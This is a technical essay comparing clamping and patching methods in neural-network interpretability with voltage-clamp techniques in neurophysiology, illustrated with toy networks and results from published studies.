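A total effect requires a new run of the model, but a direct effect can often come from stored activations alone. Before converting the final residual stream into logits, the model divides it by a normalisation factor $\sigma$, which measures the stream's overall size. Because the stream is a sum and the conversion itself is linear, the logits are linear in the components' outputs if $\sigma$ is held at its original value. For a component that wrote the vector $a$ and that the researcher clamps to $\tilde a$,

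$$DE = \frac{\tilde a - a}{\sigma}\,G\,W_U$$

where $G$ contains learned scaling factors and $W_U$ converts the stream into logits.

Holding $\sigma$ fixed changes the result of removing a component. Suppose the stream has two numbers, 3 and 4, and the model divides each by their root mean square, $\sigma$, which is about 3.54. The first number becomes 0.85. If we remove a component that wrote only the 4, $\sigma$ drops to 2.12 and the first number becomes 1.41, although nothing that wrote to it has changed. With $\sigma$ frozen, the first number stays at 0.85.

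Some methods do not freeze $\sigma$. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes a denoising version. Just before the final normalisation in the corrupted run, the experimenter subtracts the component's output from the stream and adds its output from the clean run. The change does not affect any later layer, but the final normalisation acts on the altered stream. Subtracting this direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect, which is the component's influence through later layers.

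In the toy network the indirect effect is 0 − 2 = −2, so A lowers the output by 2 through B. A separate experiment, in which B reads a stream without A while A's 2 still goes to the output, confirms this. B then writes 3, and the output rises from 3 to 5. The two results agree because the toy output is a plain sum. After a normalisation or another nonlinear step, direct and indirect effects measured separately may not add up to the total, because the size of one can depend on the other.

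A component's place in the network also matters. McGrath and colleagues note that only components at the final token position can directly affect the next-token logits, because anything written at an earlier position must first pass through an attention head. In the 7-billion-parameter model they studied, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the effects of ablating very late layers were almost entirely direct. The two measures disagreed in most layers, largely because later layers compensated for the ablation.

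The result of patching a component and letting everything later react has different names in different papers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the language of causal mediation analysis, in which the change of prompt is the cause and the component is a mediator between prompt and answer. They would call the result a natural indirect effect, because it is the part of the prompt's effect that passes through the component. In McGrath and colleagues' terms, it is the component's total effect.

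Neither effect shows where a contribution originates. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weight Patching* that a module that seems important under activation patching may only pass on or amplify what earlier modules computed. They swap a module's weights between two related models instead of its activations.

### Freeing only chosen routes

Between letting everything react and letting nothing react, a researcher can free some routes and hold the rest. This is called path patching. In the toy network, A reaches the output by two routes, one straight and one through B. Giving each route its own copy of A makes it possible to clamp them separately:

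$$\text{output} = A_1 + \max(0,\,3 - A_2)$$

| | B reads $A_2 = 2$ | B reads $A_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1 = 2$ goes to the output | 3 (ordinary run) | 5 (only the route through B changes) |
| $A_1 = 0$ goes to the output | 1 (only the straight route changes) | 3 (both routes change) |

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method to study how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence that has Mary and John going to a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". To measure how one attention head, the sender, affects some later part of the model, the receiver, they proceeded as follows:

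1. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a matched sentence with three unrelated names, and saved the activations.
2. They ran the original sentence again with the sender set to its value from the matched sentence and all the other heads frozen, meaning held at their values from the first run. The MLPs and normalisations could react.
3. They saved the value that the receiver took in this run.
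4. They ran the original sentence once more with the receiver clamped to the saved value, let everything after it react, and compared the logit difference with that of an ordinary run.

When the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, this measures the head's direct effect on the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) sharply lowered the logit difference between the two names, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three copy a name from earlier in the sentence. The team then used the queries of these heads, the vectors that determine where each head attends, as the receiver and found four earlier heads that steer their attention towards the right name.

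McGrath and colleagues use "direct effect" more narrowly than Wang and colleagues, who did not freeze the MLPs. If B in the toy network is an attention head, Wang and colleagues' 2022 procedure freezes it at 1, and the measured direct effect is 2. If B is an MLP, the procedure lets it change in response, so the output stays at 3 and the measured direct effect is 0. A reported direct effect is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what the experimenters held fixed.

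Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They write the network out in full and give each occurrence of the input its own label. For a network with two layer functions, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to the stream, this gives

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

There are four routes from input to output, and each further layer doubles the number. The researcher feeds the real input to the routes hypothesized to be important and a different input to the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

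They tried this on induction, a model's tendency to continue a repeated phrase the way it went the first time. For example, after "Aunt Sally" has appeared once, another "Aunt" makes "Sally" likely. In the simplest account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to a token marked "Aunt" and copies it. The test model had two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. They scored hypotheses on a scale where 0 per cent means doing no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100 per cent means reproducing the model's loss on every example.

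An induction head has three inputs: the query, the keys that the query is compared with, and the values that the head copies. When only one input was restricted to the routes in the simple account, the share explained was 64 per cent for the values, about 53 per cent for the keys and 49 per cent for the query. When all three were restricted, it was 28 per cent. Allowing other first-layer heads to pass on information about the same tokens raised it to 49 per cent. The simple account was right about some routes but omitted others that the model used, and these omissions would have been hard to see by ablating whole heads.

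### What attribution graphs freeze

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, uses freezing on a much larger scale. The team trains a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs from learned features, few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The team then draws an attribution graph for a given prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the candidate answers, and its edges are the direct effects of one node on another. Extra nodes account for what the features fail to reproduce, so the model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs matches the original exactly on that prompt. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* can make these graphs.

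A direct effect between two features is only simple to define if everything between them is linear. The transcoder replaces the MLPs, which are the largest nonlinear part, but attention and normalisation remain. Leaving normalisation aside, an attention head at position $i$ computes

$$a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix, and the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much the head takes from position $j$. The weights depend on the stream in a nonlinear way. Ameisen and colleagues freeze them at the values they had on the prompt, together with the normalisation factors. The head's output is then linear in $x$, and the input to each feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier nodes:

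$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature, and $w_{s\to t}$ combines all the linear routes from it to the later feature. The later feature becomes active if $h_t$ exceeds a threshold. Each edge in the graph is one term of this sum.

The membrane equation has a similar structure. If the conductance $g_{Na}$ could be held fixed, the sodium current would be a straight-line function of voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley instead held the voltage fixed and observed how the conductance changed. An attribution graph fixes the attention weights, which are the counterpart of the conductance. This makes the arithmetic easy but leaves out how the weights were computed.

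Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless". Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but does not show why the model attended to it, which is the central step in induction. In another example, the model picks (B) 1945 as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)" but omits the step that identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers and confirmed by intervention that they matter, but could only guess how attention uses them.

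### Checking a graph by holding a range of layers

The graph describes the rewritten model, so researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. This is awkward because a feature writes to several layers. If an experimenter added the feature's output at every layer during a run, the change at layer 2 might already have caused part of the change at layer 3, and the experiment would count that part twice.

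Their solution, constrained patching, is to choose a range of layers and calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range would be if the feature's activation alone were different. They then clamp the MLPs to those values and let the layers after the range react. In the toy network, if A is clamped to 0 and the range stops before B, B reacts and the output stays at 3, which shows A's total effect. If the range includes B, B stays at 1 and the output falls to 1, which shows A's direct effect.

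The same thing happens in a real model, though the measured effect can change in the opposite direction. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", an 18-layer research model completes the acronym with "DAG". Features for the word "Analytics" act mostly through later features, from about layer 13 onwards, that promote parts of the acronym. As expected, as the clamped range grew, the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features levelled off before layer 13 and then shrank, because the clamp prevented the later features from passing it on.

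Many of the interventions had the effects expected from the graphs. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 to "36+59=", and the graph for this prompt has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the wrong last digit but roughly the right size. On 20 prompts for the smaller model, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature on the second.

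These checks are weaker than they may seem. If attention is also frozen during the intervention, a direct edge is almost certain to pass, because the intervention and the graph use the same linear calculation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A lowers B "for free", so only the effects on C and beyond test the graph. In the acronym experiments, they also chose the range that gave the largest effect on the answer for each group of features. They often had to push features to negative values rather than to 0 to change an answer, which raises the separate problem of what value to choose.

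In a broader comparison, the rewritten and original models' responses pointed in similar directions one layer after a disturbance, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the responses. The team also tried an alternative, iterative patching, which recalculates the features within the range and so includes their reactions. However, errors can accumulate as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

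### Equal contributions with unequal effects

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, give a clear example of two interventions with nearly the same immediate contribution and very different final effects. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, to "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." The model answers 17, but increasing the activation of a single neuron in layer 29 just before the answer changes it to 15. Both answers begin with 1, so the change appears only in the second digit. The researchers measured the log-odds of 7 against 5 after the model had written the 1. This margin was +0.390 nat in the ordinary run and −0.030 in the edited one. (A nat is a unit on the natural-log scale; 0.1 nat changes the odds by about 10 per cent.)

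They then reversed part of the edit's influence at layer 33. In one intervention they replaced the output of attention head 26, and in another they replaced the outputs of the layer's 31 other heads. The replacement values came from a run in which some of the information stored at the edited position was restored to its unedited state. The two changes were almost equal in size, and when read directly from the stream, they moved the margin towards 7 by 0.0224 and 0.0232 nat respectively. By the end of the network, however, replacing head 26's output had moved the margin by 0.153 nat, while replacing the other heads' outputs had moved it by only 0.034 nat.

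Huang and Liu tested whether later MLPs caused the difference by holding the MLP outputs in layers 34 and 35 at their values from the edited run without either replacement.

| MLP outputs held | Effect of head 26 (nat) | Effect of the other heads (nat) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.153 | 0.034 |
| Layer 34 | 0.088 | 0.062 |
| Layer 35 | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| Both | 0.033 | 0.031 |

Holding both cut the gap from 0.119 to 0.0025 nat. Such a gap could not arise in the toy network, because B reads a single number and must respond the same way to equal changes. A real stream has many dimensions, so two changes can push equally towards "7" and still differ in the directions that later MLPs read.

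Huang and Liu reconstructed the middle rows of the table from saved activations, without new runs. These rows also show that layer 34 has no fixed role. Holding it weakened the effect of head 26 but strengthened that of the other heads. On a second prompt, its role also depended on layer 35. Letting layer 34 react raised the effect of the other heads by 0.011 nat when layer 35 was free and lowered it by 0.012 nat when layer 35 was held.

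These results are for one pathway in one model. Huang and Liu selected the first prompt because the edit changed its answer, which was possible because 17 and 15 were nearly tied. The margin between those answers was 0.39 nat, compared with a median of about 20 in the set of 18 prompts it came from. On the second prompt, holding both MLPs fixed reversed the order of the two effects instead of making them equal. Only one of twelve new wordings met the conditions for the test. With that wording, the gap fell from 0.147 to 0.010 nat, but the answer stayed at 17. The experiment shows that later layers can respond very differently to similar contributions, but not how often they do.

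### Routes that oppose each other

In *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, Shu (2026) clamped late layers to divide one effect among several routes. The prompts give two facts, such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and ask about one of the people. Shu made a small change to a middle layer, along a direction that represents how the two attributes are related, and measured how fast the model's preference for the right attribute changed.

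He repeated the measurement while holding a chosen set of late attention layers, a set of late MLPs, or both at their unedited values. The effect is $\beta_0$ with nothing held, $\beta_A$ with the attention layers held, $\beta_M$ with the MLPs held, and $\beta_{AM}$ with both held. The effect through routes that avoid both sets is therefore $\beta_{AM}$. The effect through attention alone is $\beta_M - \beta_{AM}$, through MLPs alone it is $\beta_A - \beta_{AM}$, and through both it is the remainder, $\beta_0 - \beta_A - \beta_M + \beta_{AM}$.

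| Route (effects in thousandths) | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Around both sets | −0.7 | +4.2 |
| Through attention only | −12.7 | +4.2 |
| Through MLPs only | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| Through both | +6.0 | −0.6 |
| Total | −7.4 | +5.2 |

In Llama, routes through both attention and MLPs offset nearly half of what attention alone transmitted. In Qwen, the MLP-only routes opposed both the attention-only routes and the routes that bypassed attention and MLPs. The smallest value through MLPs in Llama and the value through both attention and MLPs in Qwen are statistically indistinguishable from zero. A total effect does not show this opposition. With only the MLPs held fixed, the effect in Llama would be −13.4, almost twice the total.

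The four values add up to the total by construction, so their sum is not a check on the method, just as the sum of the two currents was not in 1952. The values can be interpreted as effects along separate routes because Shu measured local derivatives, which are rates of change for very small edits, and at that scale the effects along different routes add. With a large clamp, they may not. The evidence is also limited to two small models, 64 groups of short artificial sentences, and sets of layers chosen on the basis of an earlier analysis.

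Shu also compared what a component writes in an ordinary run with what it transmits when something earlier changes, and the two can have opposite signs. The MLP in layer 28 of Qwen supported the right choice in an ordinary run but reduced the effect of the edit. Component B in the toy network behaves the same way. It adds 1 to the output in an ordinary run, but if A writes 0.1 more, B writes 0.1 less.

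## Choosing the value to hold it at

In the toy network, clamping component A anywhere from 0 to 3 leaves the output at 3, but clamping it to 5 raises the output to 5. A researcher who tried only one value would conclude that A has no effect or a large one, depending on the value. Physiologists had the same difficulty with membrane voltage. They dealt with it by holding the membrane at many voltages in turn and, later, by making it repeat its natural changes in voltage.

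### Voltage steps and replayed action potentials

Hodgkin and colleagues stepped an axon to a series of voltages, from 65 millivolts below rest to 130 millivolts above it. They plotted the ionic current against the voltage, both at 0.63 milliseconds into each step and after the current had settled. With depolarisations below 12 millivolts, the early current ran outward, which would return an unclamped membrane to rest. Between 12 and 106 millivolts it ran inward, which would depolarise the membrane further, and above 106 millivolts it ran outward again. The late current was outward at every depolarisation.

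No single voltage step could have revealed this pattern. At 106 millivolts, for example, the early current is zero even though the sodium channels are wide open. The zero crossing at 12 millivolts also explains the axon's firing threshold.

The channels' response to a voltage step also depends on what happens before it. *Phenomenological models of NaV1.5* describes protocols for the main sodium channel of the heart. One steps the membrane from −90 to +60 millivolts in increments of 5, which gives 31 records. Another holds the membrane for half a second at a voltage that varies between −120 and 0 millivolts, then always tests the channel at −10, to measure how many channels are still available. A third gives two pulses to −20 millivolts and varies the gap between them from 0.1 to 1,000 milliseconds, to measure how fast the channels recover.

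Horváth, Szentandrássy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Coordination of Cardiac Ion Channels With Action Potential Clamp Technique*, point out what it takes to predict a channel's current during an action potential from such records. The experimenter has to silence every other current, often with drugs and unnatural solutions, and then assume that the channel behaves the same way in normal surroundings. The action potential clamp measures the current directly instead:

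1. The experimenter leaves the voltage free and records an action potential from the cell.
2. The amplifier replays this recording to the same cell as the command voltage. The cell would produce this voltage anyway, so the amplifier has to supply almost no current.
3. A selective drug blocks one kind of channel. The amplifier now supplies the current that the blocked channels no longer carry.
4. The experimenter subtracts this record from the one made before the drug, which leaves the current those channels carry during the action potential.

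Because the voltage repeats exactly, the other voltage-dependent channels should not react to the loss. In the toy network, this corresponds to removing A while holding B at 1. The experiment therefore does not show how the action potential would change without the blocked channels. It is also only as specific as the drug, so physiologists call the current blocked by the drug E4031 the "E4031-sensitive current."

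Voltage steps and the action potential clamp can give different results. Horváth and colleagues describe work on calcium currents in cells from the inner and outer layers of a dog's heart wall. With voltage steps, the currents did not differ significantly in voltage dependence or in how fast they switched on and off. Under the action potential clamp, the current in the outer cells had a second peak that the current in the inner cells lacked. The channels may respond to voltage in the same way in both layers but carry different currents because the action potentials have different shapes.

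Voltage steps are needed to predict how a channel would behave at voltages the cell has not reached. The action potential clamp measures the current a channel carries during one natural action potential, without relying on a model. The result may not apply to another cell, since raising the plateau by a few millivolts can substantially increase the potassium currents.

Replaying an action potential also tests rules derived from voltage steps. *A Novel Method for the Description of Voltage-Gated Ionic Currents* applies an action potential to a computer model of nerve terminals in the rat hippocampus that was based on voltage steps. The model's potassium current differed significantly from the measured one. Using the Goldman-Hodgkin-Katz equation, in which current is not simply proportional to the driving voltage, resolved the discrepancy.

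### Values for removing a component

Network researchers can read a component's output in an ordinary run without such a replay, but to remove the component they must choose what to put in its place. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm the network's performance. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may make later components treat the input as a different one or put them in a state that never arose in training.

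To see how the two differ, suppose a component writes 10 on half of all inputs and 12 on the other half, and the network subtracts 11, so the output is −1 or +1.

| Replacement | Output | Average squared error against the original output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −11 | 122 |
| The average, 11 | 0 | 1 |
| The value from a random input | −1 or +1 | 2 |
| The value from an input of the opposite kind | The wrong one of −1 and +1 | 4 |
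| The constant with the lowest error, 11 | 0 | 1 |

No constant gives a figure below 1, so deletion accounts for 1 of each figure. Spoofing accounts for the rest, which for zero is almost the whole figure.

Zero is still a popular choice because it requires no data, and for many components it is close to the usual value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that most of the attention neurons they examined in the language model RoBERTa had activations centred near zero. A minority did not, and one had two peaks, neither at zero.

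Holding a neuron at its average also causes problems when its activations cluster around two values. Suppose a component writes −1 and +1 equally often and the network squares the result, so the output is always 1. The average is 0, which the component never writes, and holding it there changes the output to 0. A researcher would conclude that the component carries important information, even though the network doesn't use the difference between its two values.

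A value from a random input is one that the component really produces, but it may clash with what the rest of the network has computed about the current input. When Pochinkov and colleagues ablated half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60 per cent to 48 with zeros, 50 with averages and 51 with each neuron's most common value. With values from other inputs, it fell to between 18 and 27 per cent. Those inputs were random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, so the clash was probably worse than it would be with ordinary sentences. The ranking of the methods also varied between models. With 90 per cent of RoBERTa's attention neurons ablated, zero did better than the most common value.

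A matched input reduces the clash because it shares almost everything with the original. But someone has to construct the pairs, which is difficult for broad behaviours and may be impossible for some. Li and Janson call this method a partial ablation because the replacement value depends on the prompt and may still carry useful information about it. A total ablation uses a value independent of the prompt.

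Their own proposal is to search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, L\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's ordinary output on input $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with the component clamped to $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. In practice they start from the average and adjust it by gradient descent. No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than clamping to $a^*$. If replacements are drawn at random, independently of the input, the expected loss is an average of the expected losses for different constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

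Li and Janson compared the methods on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small. For the median component, the loss with the optimised constant was 11 per cent of the loss with zero, 18 per cent of the loss with a random input's value and 33 per cent of the loss with the average. They attribute the rest of the loss to spoofing, which would mean that zero ablation of a typical component mostly measured damage done by the zero. The optimised constant also gave the ranking of components closest to the matched input's, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero.

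The optimised constant also has weaknesses. $a^*$ need not be a value that the component ever takes, and it has to be found again for each task. Holding the component at $a^*$ shows how well the network could perform without the component's information, which is a narrower question than what the component normally does.

### A constant or another input's value

A constant and a value from another input remove different information. In the Colosseum example, replacing an MLP layer's output with its average removes everything the layer computed about the prompt, including anything that marks the subject as a European landmark. Replacing it with the layer's output on the Louvre prompt removes only what differs between the two prompts. If the layer writes "European landmark" in both runs, patching can't show whether the model depends on that information. A small patching effect therefore shows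 that the layer matters little to the choice between Rome and Paris, but the layer may still matter a great deal to whether the model names a city at all.

A level set by hand, such as 2.0 for a feature, tests how the network responds to that level, whether or not any input would produce it. Many experiments use a variant called steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream:

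$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the stream, $v$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. Steering moves the stream by the same amount on every prompt but does not fix where it ends up. If a feature stands at 1 on one prompt and 6 on another, adding 5 takes it to 6 and 11, while clamping it to 5 raises it on the first prompt and lowers it on the second.

### Thresholds and saturation

The sweep in *Flash Interpretability* (Davies, 2025) looks much like a current-voltage curve. Davies clamped a neuron in layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B to values from −500 to 500 and recorded the probability that the model would continue "My favourite animal is" with "dog". Strongly negative values reduced the probability to zero and strongly positive ones raised it above 0.9. The curve was much steeper for a second neuron, in the last layer, which controlled the probability of "California" after "I live in". That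 probability approached 1 at strongly negative values.

Testing only positive values would have missed what the California neuron can do. Davies calls the sign curious. This may be because he identified the neurons by the weights they use to read the stream, while the direction they write in depends on other weights.

Such probability curves can show a threshold and a plateau even when the neuron changes the logit difference by the same amount at every step. If only two answers are possible and the logit difference between them is $\Delta$, the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, so differences of −4, 0 and 4 give probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. Plotting the logit difference as well shows whether the network itself has stopped responding. It often does at extreme values, because the final normalisation divides the residual stream by its size.

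In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how much thresholds differ between features. They steered Gemma-2-2B with 100 learned features at strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded, for each feature, the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate on a set of prompts by 10 percentage points. This threshold was 2 for 23 features, 3 for 39 and 5 for 25. No feature had a threshold below 2, and 12 had none in the range tested. An experimenter who used only a strength of 2 would have reported 77 of the 100 features as ineffective, even though most of those 77 worked at higher strengths.

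A feature with a low threshold may not be powerful itself. Khan and colleagues found that features tended to need less strength when many other features had similar directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, a push of $\alpha$ along one is also a push of about $\alpha c$ along the other, so the similar features may supply part of the effect. The relationship was moderate at its strongest, with a rank correlation of −0.55, and it faded in the deepest layers.

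More strength can also reverse an effect. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why with a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. The steering direction is the difference between the average activation on texts that express a concept and on texts that do not. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ after the first group of texts minus that after the second. Steering then multiplies each token's original probability $p_0(z)$ by an exponential factor:

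$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the average for all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with $\alpha$, so it eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest $M$. With three tokens, the formula gives:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Token with $M=0$ | Token with $M=1$ | Token with $M=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
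| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | under 1% | 6% | 94% |

Steering appears to promote the middle token at a strength of 3 and suppress it at 5. The peak also moves with the prompt, because $p_0$ changes too. This model simplifies concepts into neat sets of tokens, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven language models.

Whole behaviours also rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of most personality traits peaked at low to moderate strengths, while the coherence of the answers kept falling as strength increased. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a less regular case. Moderate steering towards tool use made the model perform worse, and stronger steering produced a new, stable pattern of behaviour, so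 results at the two extremes would not have predicted the effect in between.

### Values outside the natural range

A wide sweep is likely to go outside the range of values that the network produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that some published experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. Ameisen and colleagues used negative feature values, which features of that kind never take in an ordinary run. Large steps also tend to increase the interaction term, the part of an effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network.

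Grant and colleagues show that even modest patches can produce unnatural activations. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates and that its natural values for one class of input fill a disc of radius $r$. One input gives the point $(r, 0)$, measured from the centre, and another gives $(0, r)$. A researcher who takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gets $(r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is

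$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

Both coordinates are values that the class takes, but their combination lies well outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes rules this out. Replacing the whole activation avoids the problem at that point in the network, though the new activation may still form an unnatural combination with the rest of the stream.

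Grant and colleagues then looked for such divergence in Llama-based language models, using three common interventions. The first added the difference between two average activations. The second replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, which are built from learned features. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in the activation space encode a proposed variable and swaps the activations' components along those directions between runs. They compared activations using earth mover's distance, roughly the least average distance that the points of one cloud must travel to form the other. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. They stress that this does not by itself invalidate the methods.

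Some divergence is harmless because it doesn't affect what later layers compute. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and nothing after that point changes. If later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 3 to 1 has no effect, even if 1 never occurs naturally in that context. But whether a divergence is harmless depends on what the researcher is claiming. A change that cancels out in a layer's total output could still mislead a researcher studying the individual weights.

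They call divergence pernicious when it switches on a pathway that is normally inactive. Their example is a small network with four inputs and three hidden units. Each hidden unit outputs 0 unless its input is positive. The score is the sum of the three units' outputs, and a score above 0 means class A. To turn a class B input into class A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$.

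| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the shift | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the shift | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both shifted activations as class A, as the researcher hoped. But it does so for one of them through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The output alone would seem to confirm that the researcher had found how the network recognises class A.

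Grant and colleagues add that moving the shifted activation to the nearest point between the two natural class A activations removes the effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that point is the average of the two, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Its score is 0, so the network does not recognise it as class A either. Average ablation can fail for the same reason.

The harm may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a separate context value can push the answer towards a third class, C. When the shift switches on unit 3, the answer is A if the context value is below 0.75 and C if it is above. None of the natural activations would produce C at a context value of 0.9. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would see nothing wrong. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a related illusion in interventions on subspaces.

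As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search. For each intervention, they average natural activations in which the variables already have the intended values. The penalty, which they call the counterfactual latent loss, grows with the distance and angle between the altered activation and this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing the intervention's accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with only a modified version of the penalty cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99 per cent in both cases. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes left out of training.

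The penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful divergence, and a smaller divergence can still switch on a hidden pathway. It also requires natural examples with the right combination of variables, and the modified version has worked only in simple artificial settings. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling which divergences are harmful. They recommend reporting any divergence that affects later layers and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

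### Matching the value to the claim

A reasonable rule is to use the smallest departure from natural values that can still test the claim.

| Claim | Value to use |
|---|---|
| The difference between two inputs passes through this component | Its value on the matched input, patched in both directions |
| The network needs what this component carries about the input | An optimised constant, with the average as a cheaper check |
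| The component acts only above a certain level, or stops having more effect | A sweep over the levels it reaches on ordinary inputs |
| Raising this feature can change the model's behaviour | Any level that works, reported together with the quality of the output |

Before a sweep, the researcher should record the component's values on a large set of ordinary inputs, then mark their range on the resulting curve. If a feature never exceeds 4 on ordinary text and the behaviour changes only when the feature is held at 40, the experiment shows that the feature can control the model, but not that the model uses it to produce that behaviour.

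## Finding out what the clamp fails to hold

A voltage clamp can fail in two ways. Part of the membrane may not be at the command voltage, even though the amplifier's reading matches it. Or the voltage may be right, but the channels also respond to something the clamp does not control, such as calcium inside the cell. In a neural network, the software holds the chosen value exactly, but the information the researcher meant to remove may still reach the output by another route.

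### Resistance between the amplifier and the membrane

Most cells are too small for the internal wires that Hodgkin and Huxley used. In the whole-cell patch clamp, which Halliwell, Plant and colleagues describe in *Voltage clamp techniques*, a single glass pipette with a tip about a micrometre wide both senses the voltage and delivers the current. The current has to pass through the narrow tip, and some of the voltage is lost there:

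$$V_{cmd} - V = I_{inj}\,R_s$$

The series resistance $R_s$ is the resistance between the electrode and the membrane. A current of 1 nanoampere through 20 megohms produces an error of 20 millivolts, which is large for sodium channels because their conductance depends steeply on voltage.

Series resistance also slows the clamp, because the current that charges the membrane's capacitance has to pass through the same tip. After a step, the remaining error shrinks as $e^{-t/(R_s C)}$. With 20 megohms and 40 picofarads, the time constant $R_s C$ is 0.8 milliseconds. After that long, a 100-millivolt step is still about 37 millivolts short, and after 2.4 milliseconds it is about 5 millivolts short. A fast sodium current can rise and decay in that time.

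Nyaupane and Bhupatiraju (2026), in *When Does Feedback Help?*, used these two values for a simulated cell. They compared a pair of 2-millisecond pulses with a pair of 12-millisecond pulses and scored each pair by how much it improved predictions of the cell's response to another pulse. The short pair did slightly better under an ideal clamp (1.61 against 1.52 nats) and much worse with the series resistance included (0.75 against 1.30). The pulses also differed in voltage, but an imperfect clamp can evidently change which experiment is more informative.

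Amplifiers can correct part of the error by adding to the command a voltage proportional to the current. According to Halliwell and colleagues, this can compensate for 80 to 90 per cent of the series resistance, but trying to compensate for more makes the circuit oscillate. At 80 per cent, the 20-millivolt error falls to 4 millivolts.

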